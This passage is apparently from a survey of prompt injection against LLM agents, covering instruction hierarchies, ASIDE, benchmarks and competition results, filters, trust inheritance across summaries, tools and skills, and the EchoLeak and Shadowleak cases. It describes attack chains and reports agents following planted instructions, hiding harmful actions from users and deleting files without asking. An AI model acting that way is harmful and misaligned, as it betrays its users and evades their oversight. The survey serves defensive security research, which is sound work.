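OpenAI tried to train models to rank instructions by their source. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compared the language models of the time to an operating system that gives every program full privileges. It proposed ranking the developer's system message first, then the user's message, and tool results such as web pages last. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits the higher-ranked ones, and otherwise ignore it or refuse.

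"The Instruction Hierarchy" describes training GPT-3.5 Turbo to ignore instructions planted in search results. A second model was trained to insert instructions that would mislead GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was then trained to give the answer it would have given without them. This training made it more robust in every test, including against jailbreaks, which were left out of the training data, but it also refused some harmless requests.

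The training examples treated every instruction in a search result as one to ignore. The principle behind them is less strict and allows a model to follow an instruction on a web page that serves the user's goal, such as a note to click a link for the match score. The simpler rule is safer, but it works poorly when a user wants the assistant to follow a setup guide.

Researchers have since added reasoning and more privilege levels to instruction hierarchies. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trains models to work out how instructions relate before answering, but covers only system and user prompts. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels, with data and tool outputs at the bottom. More levels may not be enough for an office assistant, because emails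 from the user's manager and from a stranger both arrive as tool outputs. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that models are trained on a fixed set of role labels, usually with fewer than five privilege levels, and that it is unclear whether they can generalise to more.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), also from OpenAI, is the most thorough test of this approach. The team trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between higher-ranked and lower-ranked instructions. Apart from the conflict, the tasks were easy, such as always including a certain word, so that a short program could grade the answers. An attacking model kept revising its messages as GPT-5-Mini improved. Other training examples penalised needless refusals.

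After retraining, the model resisted 100% of a fixed set of attacks in OpenAI's internal injection test, up from 44%. In a separate exercise, 127 paid testers could keep adjusting their attacks, and they succeeded against the original model on 36.2% of tasks and the retrained one on 11.7%. Only about one attempt in 250 against the retrained model succeeded, but the testers made 52 attempts per task on average. The tasks resembled those in the training data, so the exercise doesn't show how often the model would follow instructions in a hostile web page.

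Guo and colleagues define the correct response by starting with every possible response and narrowing the set with each instruction, from the highest-ranked to the lowest. The model ignores any instruction that would leave no possible responses. Applied literally, this rule would not stop the assistant from following the instruction in the stranger's email, because the assistant could both send a contract and summarise the mail.

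*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) closes this gap by also counting an action as a conflict if it goes beyond what the higher-ranked sources authorised. The model then has to find the instructions in the text and judge whether those sources authorised each one. For example, a user's request to "deal with my mail this morning" may or may not cover sending a contract, and the model has to decide because the ranking doesn't settle it.

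### Building the distinction into the model

Changing the architecture could give the model a more reliable signal. An early attempt, *Instructional Segment Embedding*, adds a learned vector to each token's embedding according to the kind of source. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) instead rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees, so "send" has one embedding as an instruction and another as data. The application chooses which to use, and third-party text cannot change that choice.

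The researchers applied ASIDE to six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and trained them normally, without attack examples. Separation on SEP was 12 to 44 percentage points higher than in similar models that used only markers and a prompt. Average attack success on the text tasks in BIPIA, the benchmark by Yi and colleagues, fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. On a harder set of injections it fell only from 45% to 36%, and it rose for one model. When the researchers gave injected text the instruction embeddings again, an ASIDE model followed it almost twice as often, which is good evidence that the rotation itself helped.

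ASIDE does not control how the model uses the signal, and the researchers tested the method only on single exchanges. It also requires the application to identify in advance which text is data. That is easy for incoming email but harder in a chat, where a user may paste a letter and a request into the same message.

### Is the weakness inherent?

Pant and colleagues try to prove a version of the NCSC's view that the weakness lies in the technology itself. They require a model's security decisions, such as whether to call a tool, to stay the same when untrusted text changes in form but not in meaning.

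One argument starts from the limits on telling trusted from untrusted text using only the model's internal numbers. If both kinds of text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of numbers they produce. TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap, so any overlap means some errors. Attention then carries the untrusted text into the calculation behind each decision. One meaning can be expressed in an unlimited number of ways and training covers only some of them, so good behaviour in training cannot guarantee good behaviour on the rest.

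Pant and colleagues conclude that perfect prevention is impossible inside such a model, but their proof shows only that there is no guarantee for an untested wording, not that the model will fail on it. A model that refused everything would satisfy their requirement, though it would be useless. They also assume that the two kinds of text overlap in the model's later layers, and their proof does not address how rare failures could become. They exempt designs that enforce separation and count ASIDE as an early example, but injections still succeed against ASIDE.

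The more optimistic side can accept that there is no guarantee and still expect failures to become rare enough for many uses. The results for GPT-5-Mini and ASIDE support this, since both improved on attacks outside their training data. The findings on role confusion are a reason for caution, because a model can do well on a benchmark by memorising what attacks look like. The case against a guarantee is strong, but how rare failures can become is still an open question.

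The pessimistic view would gain support if each new training method or architecture kept doing well on fixed tests, then failing once attackers adapted to it. The case would be more convincing if role probes showed that the style of a text still overrides its source in much larger models. A proof that attackers can always find a successful wording with reasonable effort would go further than the existing proof.

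For the optimistic view to hold, a model would need to respond to the source of a sentence, however it is phrased. Probes of the role the model assigns to each piece of text should match the application's labels, and failures should stay rare even when skilled attackers make thousands of attempts with methods absent from training. The model would also have to remain useful. It should send the contract when the user has authorised Maria's request, but report the request without acting on it when it comes from a stranger.

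## How often immediate injection succeeds

Published success rates for a single model can range from 0% to more than 50%, depending on the application, the attacker and the safeguards. The tests in this section all measure immediate injection, and their results are the baseline for judging delayed attacks.

### How a test works

A test needs a user task, an injected task and a rule for deciding whether the agent carried out the injected task. For the office assistant, the user task might be to summarise the morning's emails, and the injected task might be to send a contract to an outside address. The experimenters hide the injected task in one of the emails, run the assistant and check the outbox for the contract. They also check the summary, because an assistant that refused to open any email would have an attack success rate of 0% without doing the user's task.

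*AgentDojo* (2024), by Debenedetti and colleagues, is a widely used test of this kind, with 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that the agent works in a simulated office, bank, travel service or team chat. The hostile text is placed where outside text would normally appear, such as the body of an email. After each run, a program checks the simulated environment for actions such as sending an email or moving money, so the result doesn't depend on another language model's judgment.

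AgentDojo also gives the agent each injected task as an ordinary user request, to test whether it can do the task at all. If an agent completes a bank transfer only half the time when its user asks for it, an attacker who succeeds in 40% of runs is already close to the limit set by the agent's ability.

Utility, the score for finishing the user's task, matters most when researchers test a defence. *StepGuard* (2026), for example, puts a second model between the agent and its tools, and measures both attack success and utility. It also uses AgentDyn, a newer benchmark in which some third-party instructions are helpful. A defence that blocks every instruction in outside text could keep attack success very low but be useless on that benchmark.

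AgentDojo describes its attacks as relatively simple. A low success rate for those attacks is now weak evidence of safety, although newer work still uses the test's basic design.

### A public competition

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran a three-week competition with a $40,000 prize pool to collect new attacks. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and other developers collaborated on it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded.

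The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, agents that write code and agents that operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. In each, the participant controlled a fixed piece of outside text and the agent had one turn to respond. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. The attacker, who controls the body of a marketing message, tries to make the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

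In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply hid this from the user. A program checked the action, and a second judge scored the reply. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 8.5% of 19,600. Across all models, attackers succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on tool use, 3.1% on computer use and 2.5% on coding.

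The concealment condition lowers these figures considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also met the conditions on the reply, which gives the reported 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, only 24% of harmful actions met those conditions, so it took the harmful action roughly four times as often as its reported rate. If an assistant sends a contract to a stranger and then tells the user, the contract has still left the firm, but the user can at least respond.

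Participants could read the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages a real attacker would usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks confined to a single turn. But the 0.5% average against Opus 4.5 includes clumsy attempts by beginners, so skilled participants probably succeeded more often. Participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

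More capable models were not clearly safer. The correlation between attack success and scores on a difficult science test was −0.31, too weak to distinguish from chance with 13 models. A model's family mattered more, which suggests that developers' training methods explain much of the difference. Yi and colleagues found in 2023 that more capable models were easier to hijack, but that pattern no longer seems to hold.

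Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Against Opus 4.5, 2.5% of them worked, five times its rate in the competition. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives a third figure, 4.7%, from a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks. The three figures for Opus 4.5 differ mainly because the testers chose the attacks differently.

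### Newer models

The most detailed recent figures are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1, released in September. Anthropic and Gray Swan tested the model in several applications, with and without Anthropic's safeguards against prompt injection. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one did.

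| Application | Attempts per scenario | Without injection safeguards | With injection safeguards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Coding, older attacker | 200 | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 2.05% (18 of 40) |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.07% (2 of 14) |
| Web browsing | 10 | 2.64% (10 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) |

The attacker in the coding and computer-use tests was Shade, an automated system from Gray Swan that learns from its successes and failures. For coding, Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models on the same 40 scenarios used in the test, then ran it unchanged on the newer models. Real attackers usually can't practice on the exact task they will face, and Anthropic calls the stronger version a stress test with highly permissive assumptions about what attackers can do.

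The stronger attacker also changed which model looked safer. The older attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Claude Opus 5 with reasoning switched on, a far lower rate than against Fable 5.1. With the stronger attacker, the rate for Opus 5 rose to 90.93%, far above that for Fable 5.1.

The Fable 5.1 figures describe a product that uses more than one model. When a separate filter flags a request as possibly involving dangerous cybersecurity work, the product passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. That happened to 95% of requests in the older coding test and about 64% in the stronger one. Every successful attack in the two tests was on a request handled by Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 followed no injections in the 369 requests it answered in the older test or the 2,826 it answered in the stronger one. This is encouraging, but the filter may have diverted the most aggressive attacks,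 leaving Fable 5.1 with easier ones.

The 0% for web browsing also needs some caution because testers developed those attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and replayed them without adjusting them to Fable 5.1 or its current safeguards. The result shows that the product stopped 1,100 attempts that used attacks made for an older model, which is useful protection against attackers who reuse old attacks.

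Gray Swan also tested models from several developers on attacks collected in its competitions. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded within 15 attempts in 1.0% of cases. The rate was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others. Gray Swan ran the Claude models without their injection safeguards, while other developers' public services may have had some protection switched on, so this difference does not explain Claude's lead.

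However, the benchmark keeps changing. In July 2026, The Decoder reported a success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Opus 5, but by September the rate was 4.8%. Gray Swan had since added new competition attacks, and the later test included the hand-over to older models.

In August, OpenAI published its own figures for indirect attacks on the GPT-5.6 models. The average success rates were 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Direct attacks by OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded against Sol only about 0.05% of the time. The two tests used different attacks and environments, but the gap is large enough to suggest that resistance to hostile users does not fully carry over to hostile content.

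OpenAI's 3.77% and Anthropic's 9.26% are not directly comparable because the companies used different tasks and attackers. Their reporting has differed too. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's April safety report for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to other services, and gave a robustness score in which higher was better. Both companies also have newer models. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September, and Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 by November, when Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

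### What repeated attempts do

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the result of one does not affect the next, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is, as before,

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

An injection that succeeds in 1% of attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Cutting the rate to 0.1% lowers that chance to about 10%, but an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts again has about a 63% chance, and the extra emails are cheap to send.

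Measured results rise more slowly than the formula predicts. The table compares the two, using figures from The Decoder for Opus 4.5, VentureBeat for Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's report for Fable 5.1. The Opus 4.6 and Fable 5.1 figures come from tests without injection safeguards.

| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts | Measured | Predicted if independent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
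| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |
| Fable 5.1, coding, older attacker | 9.26% | 200 | 78% | over 99.9% |

The main reason is probably that some scenarios are much harder to break than others. Suppose an attacker tries ten scenarios, and attempts succeed 10% of the time in one and never in the other nine. The average success rate is 1%. After 100 attempts on each, the attacker has almost certainly broken only the weak one, so the share of broken scenarios is 10%, rather than the 63% expected if every scenario had a 1% success rate. The older Shade attacker's results against Fable 5.1 look similar. Almost one attempt in ten succeeded overall, but in nine of the 40 scenarios all 200 attempts failed.

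The chance that all *n* attempts fail, (1 − *p*)^*n*, is a convex function of *p*, so its average over easy and hard scenarios is higher than its value at the average *p*. Applying the formula to an average success rate from a system card therefore tends to overestimate how many scenarios an attacker will breach within *n* attempts. For the most vulnerable scenario, it underestimates the chance of a breach.

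Attackers can learn from earlier attempts. In the competition, successes against several models came faster after participants discovered an effective attack and reused it. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. The formula does not account for this learning, which makes a hundred attempts by someone who studies each failure more likely to succeed than a hundred random ones.

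Success also depends partly on chance, because a model can respond differently to the same text on different runs. Many successful attacks failed when Dziemian and colleagues tried them again on the same model. An attacker may therefore benefit from resending an email unchanged. But Anthropic points out that repeated attempts also give the target more chances to notice. A firm that blocks the sender after the third strange email, for example, limits the number of attempts.

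One attacker can also send the same email to many people. If it works on 1% of assistants, a thousand inboxes yield ten victims on average, whether or not the outcomes are independent. But assistants built on the same model may all resist an attack or mostly fail together, so the actual number could be zero or several hundred.

### What detectors and filters see

When a model still follows some injections, developers can add detectors. An input filter examines outside text before the model acts on it. For example, Anthropic's "prompt injection probes" inspect tool results and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. An action filter runs after the agent chooses a tool but before the application runs it. *StepGuard* places its guard model at this stage, and Anthropic's "auto mode" combines an action filter with the probes.

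An input filter can detect an instruction aimed at an AI assistant, but it cannot determine from the wording alone whether the user would want the assistant to follow it.

False alarms limit how strict a filter can be. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on roughly eight web pages per million in their archive. At that rate, a filter that catches 99% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary pages would catch about eight injections per million pages and raise about 10,000 false alarms. A developer who loosens the filter to keep the assistant usable will let more injections through. Firms that attackers target face the same trade-off, though with less extreme proportions.

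An action filter has better evidence because it can compare the proposed action with the user's request. Summarising email, for example, doesn't require sending a contract to anyone. The comparison is harder when the action is a normal part of the task, which is why the competition used such actions. An assistant that sorts email has to mark messages as read, so marking the wrong one looks routine. An action filter also can't catch an injection that only makes the assistant leave something out of its summary, because there is no action to inspect.

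Anthropic argues that combining the two filters helps because an attack has to get past both. If each filter missed 10% of attacks and their mistakes were unrelated, only 1% would get past both. If both missed the same attacks, 10% would still get through. An injection that resembles a normal request and calls for a normal action could plausibly get past both.

Some filters do reduce the success rate. In an earlier test of browser agents, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time with no safeguards, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Because the old safeguards barely helped, the presence of a filter is weak evidence of protection until its effect has been measured.

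The probes around Fable 5.1 cut the success rate in coding by a factor of about 4.5 against both versions of Shade. Against the stronger version, however, 200 attempts were usually still enough to succeed at least once, and the number of scenarios with a success fell only from 38 to 36. The probes would help most where an attacker gets only a few attempts.

### Defences against attackers who adapt

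Nasr and colleagues defeated twelve published defences with adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), and developers have largely accepted the paper's criticism of fixed tests. Anthropic cites it in its report on Fable 5.1, warns that testing with known attacks can give a false sense of security, and uses Shade partly for that reason. Anthropic also argues that adaptive tests exaggerate the danger in ordinary use, because real attackers seldom know the details of the target system and risk detection if they keep trying. That argument is reasonable for a scammer who sends the same email to thousands of strangers, but less convincing for an attacker who wants one firm's contracts and can buy the same assistant to practise on.

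Later results mostly support Nasr and colleagues. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to make a model reveal secrets, revising its approach over hundreds of rounds in response to the model's answers. It made more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence configurations, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. In a further test with default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 each revealed all their secrets within ten rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so later.

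The only defence that held was an output filter in the application's own code, which checked each answer before the user saw it and let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. An attacker who influenced what the model wrote still could not make the code skip this check. The test had an unusually clear rule, because the developers knew in advance what must never appear in an answer. The office assistant's developers have a harder job, since the user may later want to send a client the same contract that must not go to the stranger.

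## How trust is inherited between the components of one application

An application that ignores instructions in third-party content may still follow them once one of its own components has repeated them. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) calls this trust inheritance, where a component accepts an earlier component's output without checking it independently. A weakly protected early component can then influence later ones that have more power. The attacker doesn't have to break into any of them, because the components pass the instructions along in their normal operation.

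### From a stranger's email to a tool call

Suppose the office assistant handles mail in separate steps. A mail tool fetches the messages, a summariser condenses them, a planner decides what to do and a sending tool carries out part of the plan. The user asks the assistant to deal with the morning's mail, which includes the stranger's email.

The mail tool returns each message as a record with separate fields for sender, subject and body. At this point, a simple program can check the sender field to see whether a message came from outside the firm. The summariser then turns the records into a paragraph saying that a customer has asked about an order, Maria has moved a meeting, and a contract needs to go to a certain address. The paragraph has no sender field, so the record of each message's source is lost. The summariser might mention a sender, but a program can't rely on that.

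The planner receives the paragraph from another part of the same application and treats it as a list of things to do. It plans to answer the customer, update the calendar and send the contract. The call to the sending tool contains only a recipient and a file. The tool checks whether the assistant may send mail, and the check passes because the user gave the assistant permission. The stranger's request now has the user's authority, although every component worked as its developer intended.

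*Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) defines this kind of loss formally. Let *T*(*t*) be the set of restrictions attached to a text *t*, and let φ be a rewriting by a language model, such as a summary or a translation. "Semantic laundering" occurs when *T*(φ(*t*)) ⊂ *T*(*t*), meaning that the rewritten text keeps its content but loses at least one restriction. In the paper's example, a note about a bug in a confidential project becomes "Improved login security" after two paraphrases, so a check for the project's name no longer finds it. The stranger's email loses a different restriction, which is that the assistant should not act on it.

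### The integrity rule

Computer security has had a rule for this problem since the 1970s. Each source gets an integrity level, which represents how far the system may rely on it. Anything made from several inputs gets the lowest level among them:

*I*(output) = min *I*(inputs)

*ClawMMU* (2026), which proposes a memory system for agents, traces the rule to Biba's 1977 low-water-mark policy, under which a program that reads a less trustworthy file drops to the file's level. *Suspicious-Taint-Based Access Control for Protecting OS from Network Attacks* (2016) writes the drop as *i*(*s*) = min(*i*(*s*), *i*(*o*)), where *i* is the trust level, *s* is the program and *o* is what it reads. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) pairs this policy with Biba's ban on a program writing to anything above its own level. Together, the two rules prevent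 untrusted text from reaching a trusted file or tool through a trusted program.

When the rule is applied to the office assistant, the system prompt and the user's request have level 3, the firm's files have level 2 and email from outside has level 0. The sending tool requires at least level 2. The table compares the rule with an application that gives each output the level of the component that produced it, assuming that the developer has assigned level 3 to the application's own components.

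| Item | Made from | Level under the rule | Level if it takes its producer's standing |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Stranger's email | Outside text | 0 | 0 |
| Summary | System prompt, email | 0 | 3 |
| Plan | User's request, summary | 0 | 3 |
| Call to the sending tool | Plan, contract | 0 (refused) | 3 (accepted) |

Without the rule, the level rises from 0 to 3 at the summary. The sending tool still applies its threshold correctly, but to the wrong number. A stricter threshold would not help, because the stranger's request already has the highest level. *SPA* (2026), a design that enforces the rule, gives almost the same example, in which a summary of a low-integrity email is itself low-integrity.

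The rule also has to cover decisions. Suppose the recipient's address comes from the user's own contacts, and the email affects only whether the assistant sends anything. The call contains no words from the email, but the stranger has still caused it. *SPA* therefore lowers the integrity level of any step whose execution depends on low-integrity data.

Applying the rule strictly means assuming that the model used everything in its context window for each sentence, because nobody can reliably tell which parts it used. One email from outside then lowers the trust level of everything the assistant writes after reading it, including a reply the user wants to send. To keep the assistant useful, somebody has to be able to raise the level again, for example by approving the recipient. *ClawMMU* leaves this to the owner, while *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) requires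 support from at least two independent parties.

### How much Schwarz tested

Schwarz sorts 41 risk patterns by mechanism, such as trust passing between components or earlier text affecting later turns. A developer can use the list to check which mechanisms a defence addresses, but the measurements behind the list are much narrower in scope.

Schwarz, an independent researcher and the paper's only author, tested three hosted models in August and September 2025: an experimental version of DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. He used a small local model for some technical checks. Most tests ran 50 or 100 fresh sessions per model, with text only and all tools switched off. In many tests, an attack succeeded if the model wrote a usable plan or program for something harmful. The tests could not show whether an application would have acted on the output. The attacker in Schwarz's threat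 model uses the public interface directly, so most of the results concern hostile users rather than third-party content.

Nine of the 41 patterns have no test, including those involving caches, agent planning and the spread of unverified trust between components, which is the subject of the paper's title. Altogether, 15 patterns have no rate in the summary of results.

Schwarz's evidence for trust inheritance is related behaviour inside a single model. In the most relevant experiment, models were asked only to decode a passage, but they went further in 8% to 35% of trials. They never did so in 300 trials that presented the same passage as code to analyse. So models sometimes treated text they had just decoded as an instruction, and the framing of the task made a large difference. This makes trust inheritance between components more plausible, but the experiment had only one component.

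The results also vary widely between models. In one test, DeepSeek produced harmful output in 79% of trials, GPT-4o in 35% and Gemini in 2%. Schwarz considers this variation the strongest finding because it suggests that developers can suppress these behaviours. The paper is unclear about how the trials were scored. One passage says that two reviewers labelled at least a fifth of them, while another describes the scoring as automatic and gives no measure of agreement. The same doubts apply to the paper's tests of delayed activation.

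The three models are now several generations old. Schwarz's taxonomy is still a reasonable guide to where trust might pass unchecked, but measuring how often this happens requires studies of actual applications.

### Images, summaries and caches

A converter that turns images into text can be very accurate and still pass on a hostile instruction. Copying every word of a scanned letter correctly shows only that the words were in the letter, not that its author was honest. Under the integrity rule, the text should keep the level of whoever supplied the image, so an application should not trust the text just because it trusts the converter.

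Schwarz describes two demonstrations of this hand-off. In one, a picture contained a harmless request for an explanation, and the model gave it without mentioning the picture. In the other, the picture contained a phrase resembling a command. The model copied the phrase and sometimes appeared to interpret its task differently, but Schwarz gives no rates. According to the methods section, typed text stood in for the output of image conversion in such cases, so the demonstrations provide little evidence about real converters.

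The evidence on summaries is much better. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) studied nine coding agents that summarise their own conversation when the context window fills up, then continue from the summary. The agents store each message's role, such as user or tool, in a separate field. Before summarising, five of the nine merge the messages into one text and write the roles into it as plain-text labels. An outsider can imitate these labels in a file or web page, just as they can imitate the markers in a prompt. The summariser then records the text after a fake user label among the user's instructions.

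Dabirsiaghi planted a false approval in this way. The summary attributed it to the user in 87% to 100% of tests on the five agents that merge messages, but in none on the four that keep roles in separate fields. Those four agents often kept the planted text in their summaries too, but as something they had read in a document. A summary can therefore preserve the record of where text came from, provided the application gives the summariser that record in a form outsiders can't imitate.

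Agents do not always act on a false approval in the summary. They ran the attacker's command almost every time after short conversations, but in only roughly 20% to 40% of tests when the context window was full, as it usually is when an agent summarises. In a live test of one product, pi, the agent ran the command about 50% of the time with the false approval and 0% without it. In the other tests, the conversations were synthetic and the agent that acted on the summary had no approval prompts or sandbox. An application that restricts commands in its own code would probably run the attacker's command less often.

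The results for defences fit the integrity rule. Warning the summariser about injected instructions stopped only 13% to 25% of the false approvals. Ordinary code that compared the summary with the user's stored messages caught 77%, and wrongly downgraded 2% of legitimate content. The code did better because it checked the original record instead of relying on the summariser's account of what the user wanted. Dabirsiaghi also recommends neutralising imitation labels before merging the messages, a simple repair for the five agents.

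Summaries can also lose warnings even without an attack. Hu (*Silence Is Endorsement*, 2026) found that ordinary summarisers dropped the note that a claim was unverified in 10% to 13% of outputs, and models shortening text for memory dropped it in 36% to 90%.

Schwarz points out that cached content can re-enter an application without a new check, but gives no measurements. Suppose the assistant caches a summary of the morning's mail and reuses it in the afternoon. By then, the firm may have blocked the stranger's address and improved its filter. Neither change affects the stored summary, which now reaches the planner from the application's own cache. To prevent this, the cache would have to store the summary's integrity level and list of sources with the text, so that blocking a sender also removed anything derived from that sender's messages.

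### Tool results, tool descriptions and skills

Outside text can also gain credibility by passing through a tool. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) argues that agent software mistakes the way information arrived for a reason to believe it. A database record and another language model's opinion can both arrive as tool results, and the agent may treat them as equally reliable. The paper calls this gain in credibility "semantic laundering", a term that *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* uses for the loss of restrictions.

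For example, the assistant might have a tool that finds a client's email address. One version searches the firm's directory, and another uses a model to infer the address from recent mail. The planner receives an address from the same tool either way. If the model took the address from the stranger's email, the planner may treat the stranger's claim as a fact about the client.

Models choose tools by reading short descriptions, which usually come from the tool's supplier and can contain hostile instructions. Many applications connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets third parties offer tools from their own servers. In 2025, the security company Invariant Labs drew attention to hostile instructions in the descriptions of these tools. An application may put the descriptions of all connected tools into the context window, so a hostile one could affect the model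 even if it never calls that tool.

Unit 42 lists this among several threats to the protocol. A server can also become malicious after the user has approved it, or offer a tool with nearly the same name as a trusted one. A tool's parameters can request data that it doesn't need, such as the conversation history. The list does not include success rates, but it shows a weakness in approving a server only once, because the application may extend that approval to every later version of the server's descriptions.

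Skills can have even higher standing, because some agents load them before the user has typed anything. *Trojan's Whisper* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studied OpenClaw, an agent that can edit files and run commands on its user's computer. An OpenClaw skill can use a start-up hook to add guidance files to the agent's context, and OpenClaw treats them as trusted advice about how to work. The researchers found 134 popular skills that use these hooks, one with 221,000 downloads.

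They then wrote 26 malicious skills that presented harmful actions as good practice. One describes a software project's version history as clutter, so when the user later asks for more disk space, the agent deletes the history without asking. Across six models and 52 user requests, the attacks succeeded between 16.0% and 64.2% of the time, usually without the agent asking for confirmation. Existing scanners missed 94% of the skills. These figures come from the abstract, but the introduction gives 78 requests and success rates of up to 89%, so the exact numbers are uncertain. The tests also assumed that no sandbox limited a skill's effects.

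The scanners probably did badly because the guidance was ordinary prose. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) describes a more familiar threat, an image-generation skill with hidden code that steals a login key. A scanner can look for code that reads keys, but it can't easily identify bad advice about disk space, which may be good advice on a different computer.

A user who installs a skill has chosen to trust its author to some extent, unlike someone who receives a stranger's email. But installing a skill to tidy a calendar does not mean agreeing to let its author redefine routine maintenance. OpenClaw extends the user's limited consent to everything in the guidance files.

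### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is the best-documented case of trust inheritance in a commercial product. Copilot answers employees' questions using their firm's mail, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could extract data from it by sending one email. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May, and the details became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711.

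The attack worked once the employee asked Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email, even if they never opened the email or clicked on anything. The table reconstructs the attack chain from the discoverers' account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), and a case study, *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025).

| Hand-off | Why it seemed reasonable | What failed |
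|---|---|---|
| Email to Copilot's search | A classifier had found no injection | The instructions seemed to address the human recipient |
| Search to context window | The email matched the question | Outside mail entered alongside internal documents |
| Context window to answer | Copilot is supposed to combine sources | An outsider's text controlled the use of internal data |
| Answer to chat page | A filter removed links to outside sites | The filter missed some ways of writing a link |
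| Chat page to browser | Browsers load images automatically | Loading an image could send data without a click |
| Browser to outside server | The request went to an approved Microsoft address | A Microsoft service forwarded the request |

Ravia calls the failure at the third hand-off an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. At the final hand-off, a Microsoft Teams service acted as a confused deputy. The chat page could not contact the attacker's server, but the service could, and it did so on the page's behalf. Microsoft had approved the service's address, and that approval in effect covered any site the service would contact.

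The integrity rule would have given Copilot's answer the same integrity level as the stranger's email, because the email was one of its inputs. The chat page could then have treated every link and image in the answer as an outsider's, regardless of its format or destination. Microsoft's safeguards instead checked the wording of the email, the format of the link and the name of the destination, and the attacker found a version of each that passed. The email also asked its recipient not to mention it, so Copilot left it out of its sources and the employee had no sign that an outsider was involved.

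EchoLeak counts as immediate injection even though the email might sit in the mailbox for weeks, because Copilot first reads it while handling the request that leaks the data.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. Aim Security was selling protection against this type of flaw, so it had a reason to emphasise the danger, but Microsoft's own score suggests that the danger was real. Researchers got the whole chain to work, but the case doesn't show how often it would have worked against ordinary firms.

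The same analysis describes a similar flaw, Shadowleak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research, which could read a user's Gmail and browse the web. A hostile email made the research agent find private information in the inbox and include it in a request to the attacker's site. Shadowleak sent the data from the research service itself, not through the employee's browser as EchoLeak did, so an employer monitoring the user's browser and computer could have missed the leak. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August.

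### A browser assistant and a forged click

An application can also inherit trust from where a request appears. Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, can read web pages and act on sites where the user is logged in. In 2026, researchers found several ways to abuse it, all of which relied on a mistake about who was making the request.

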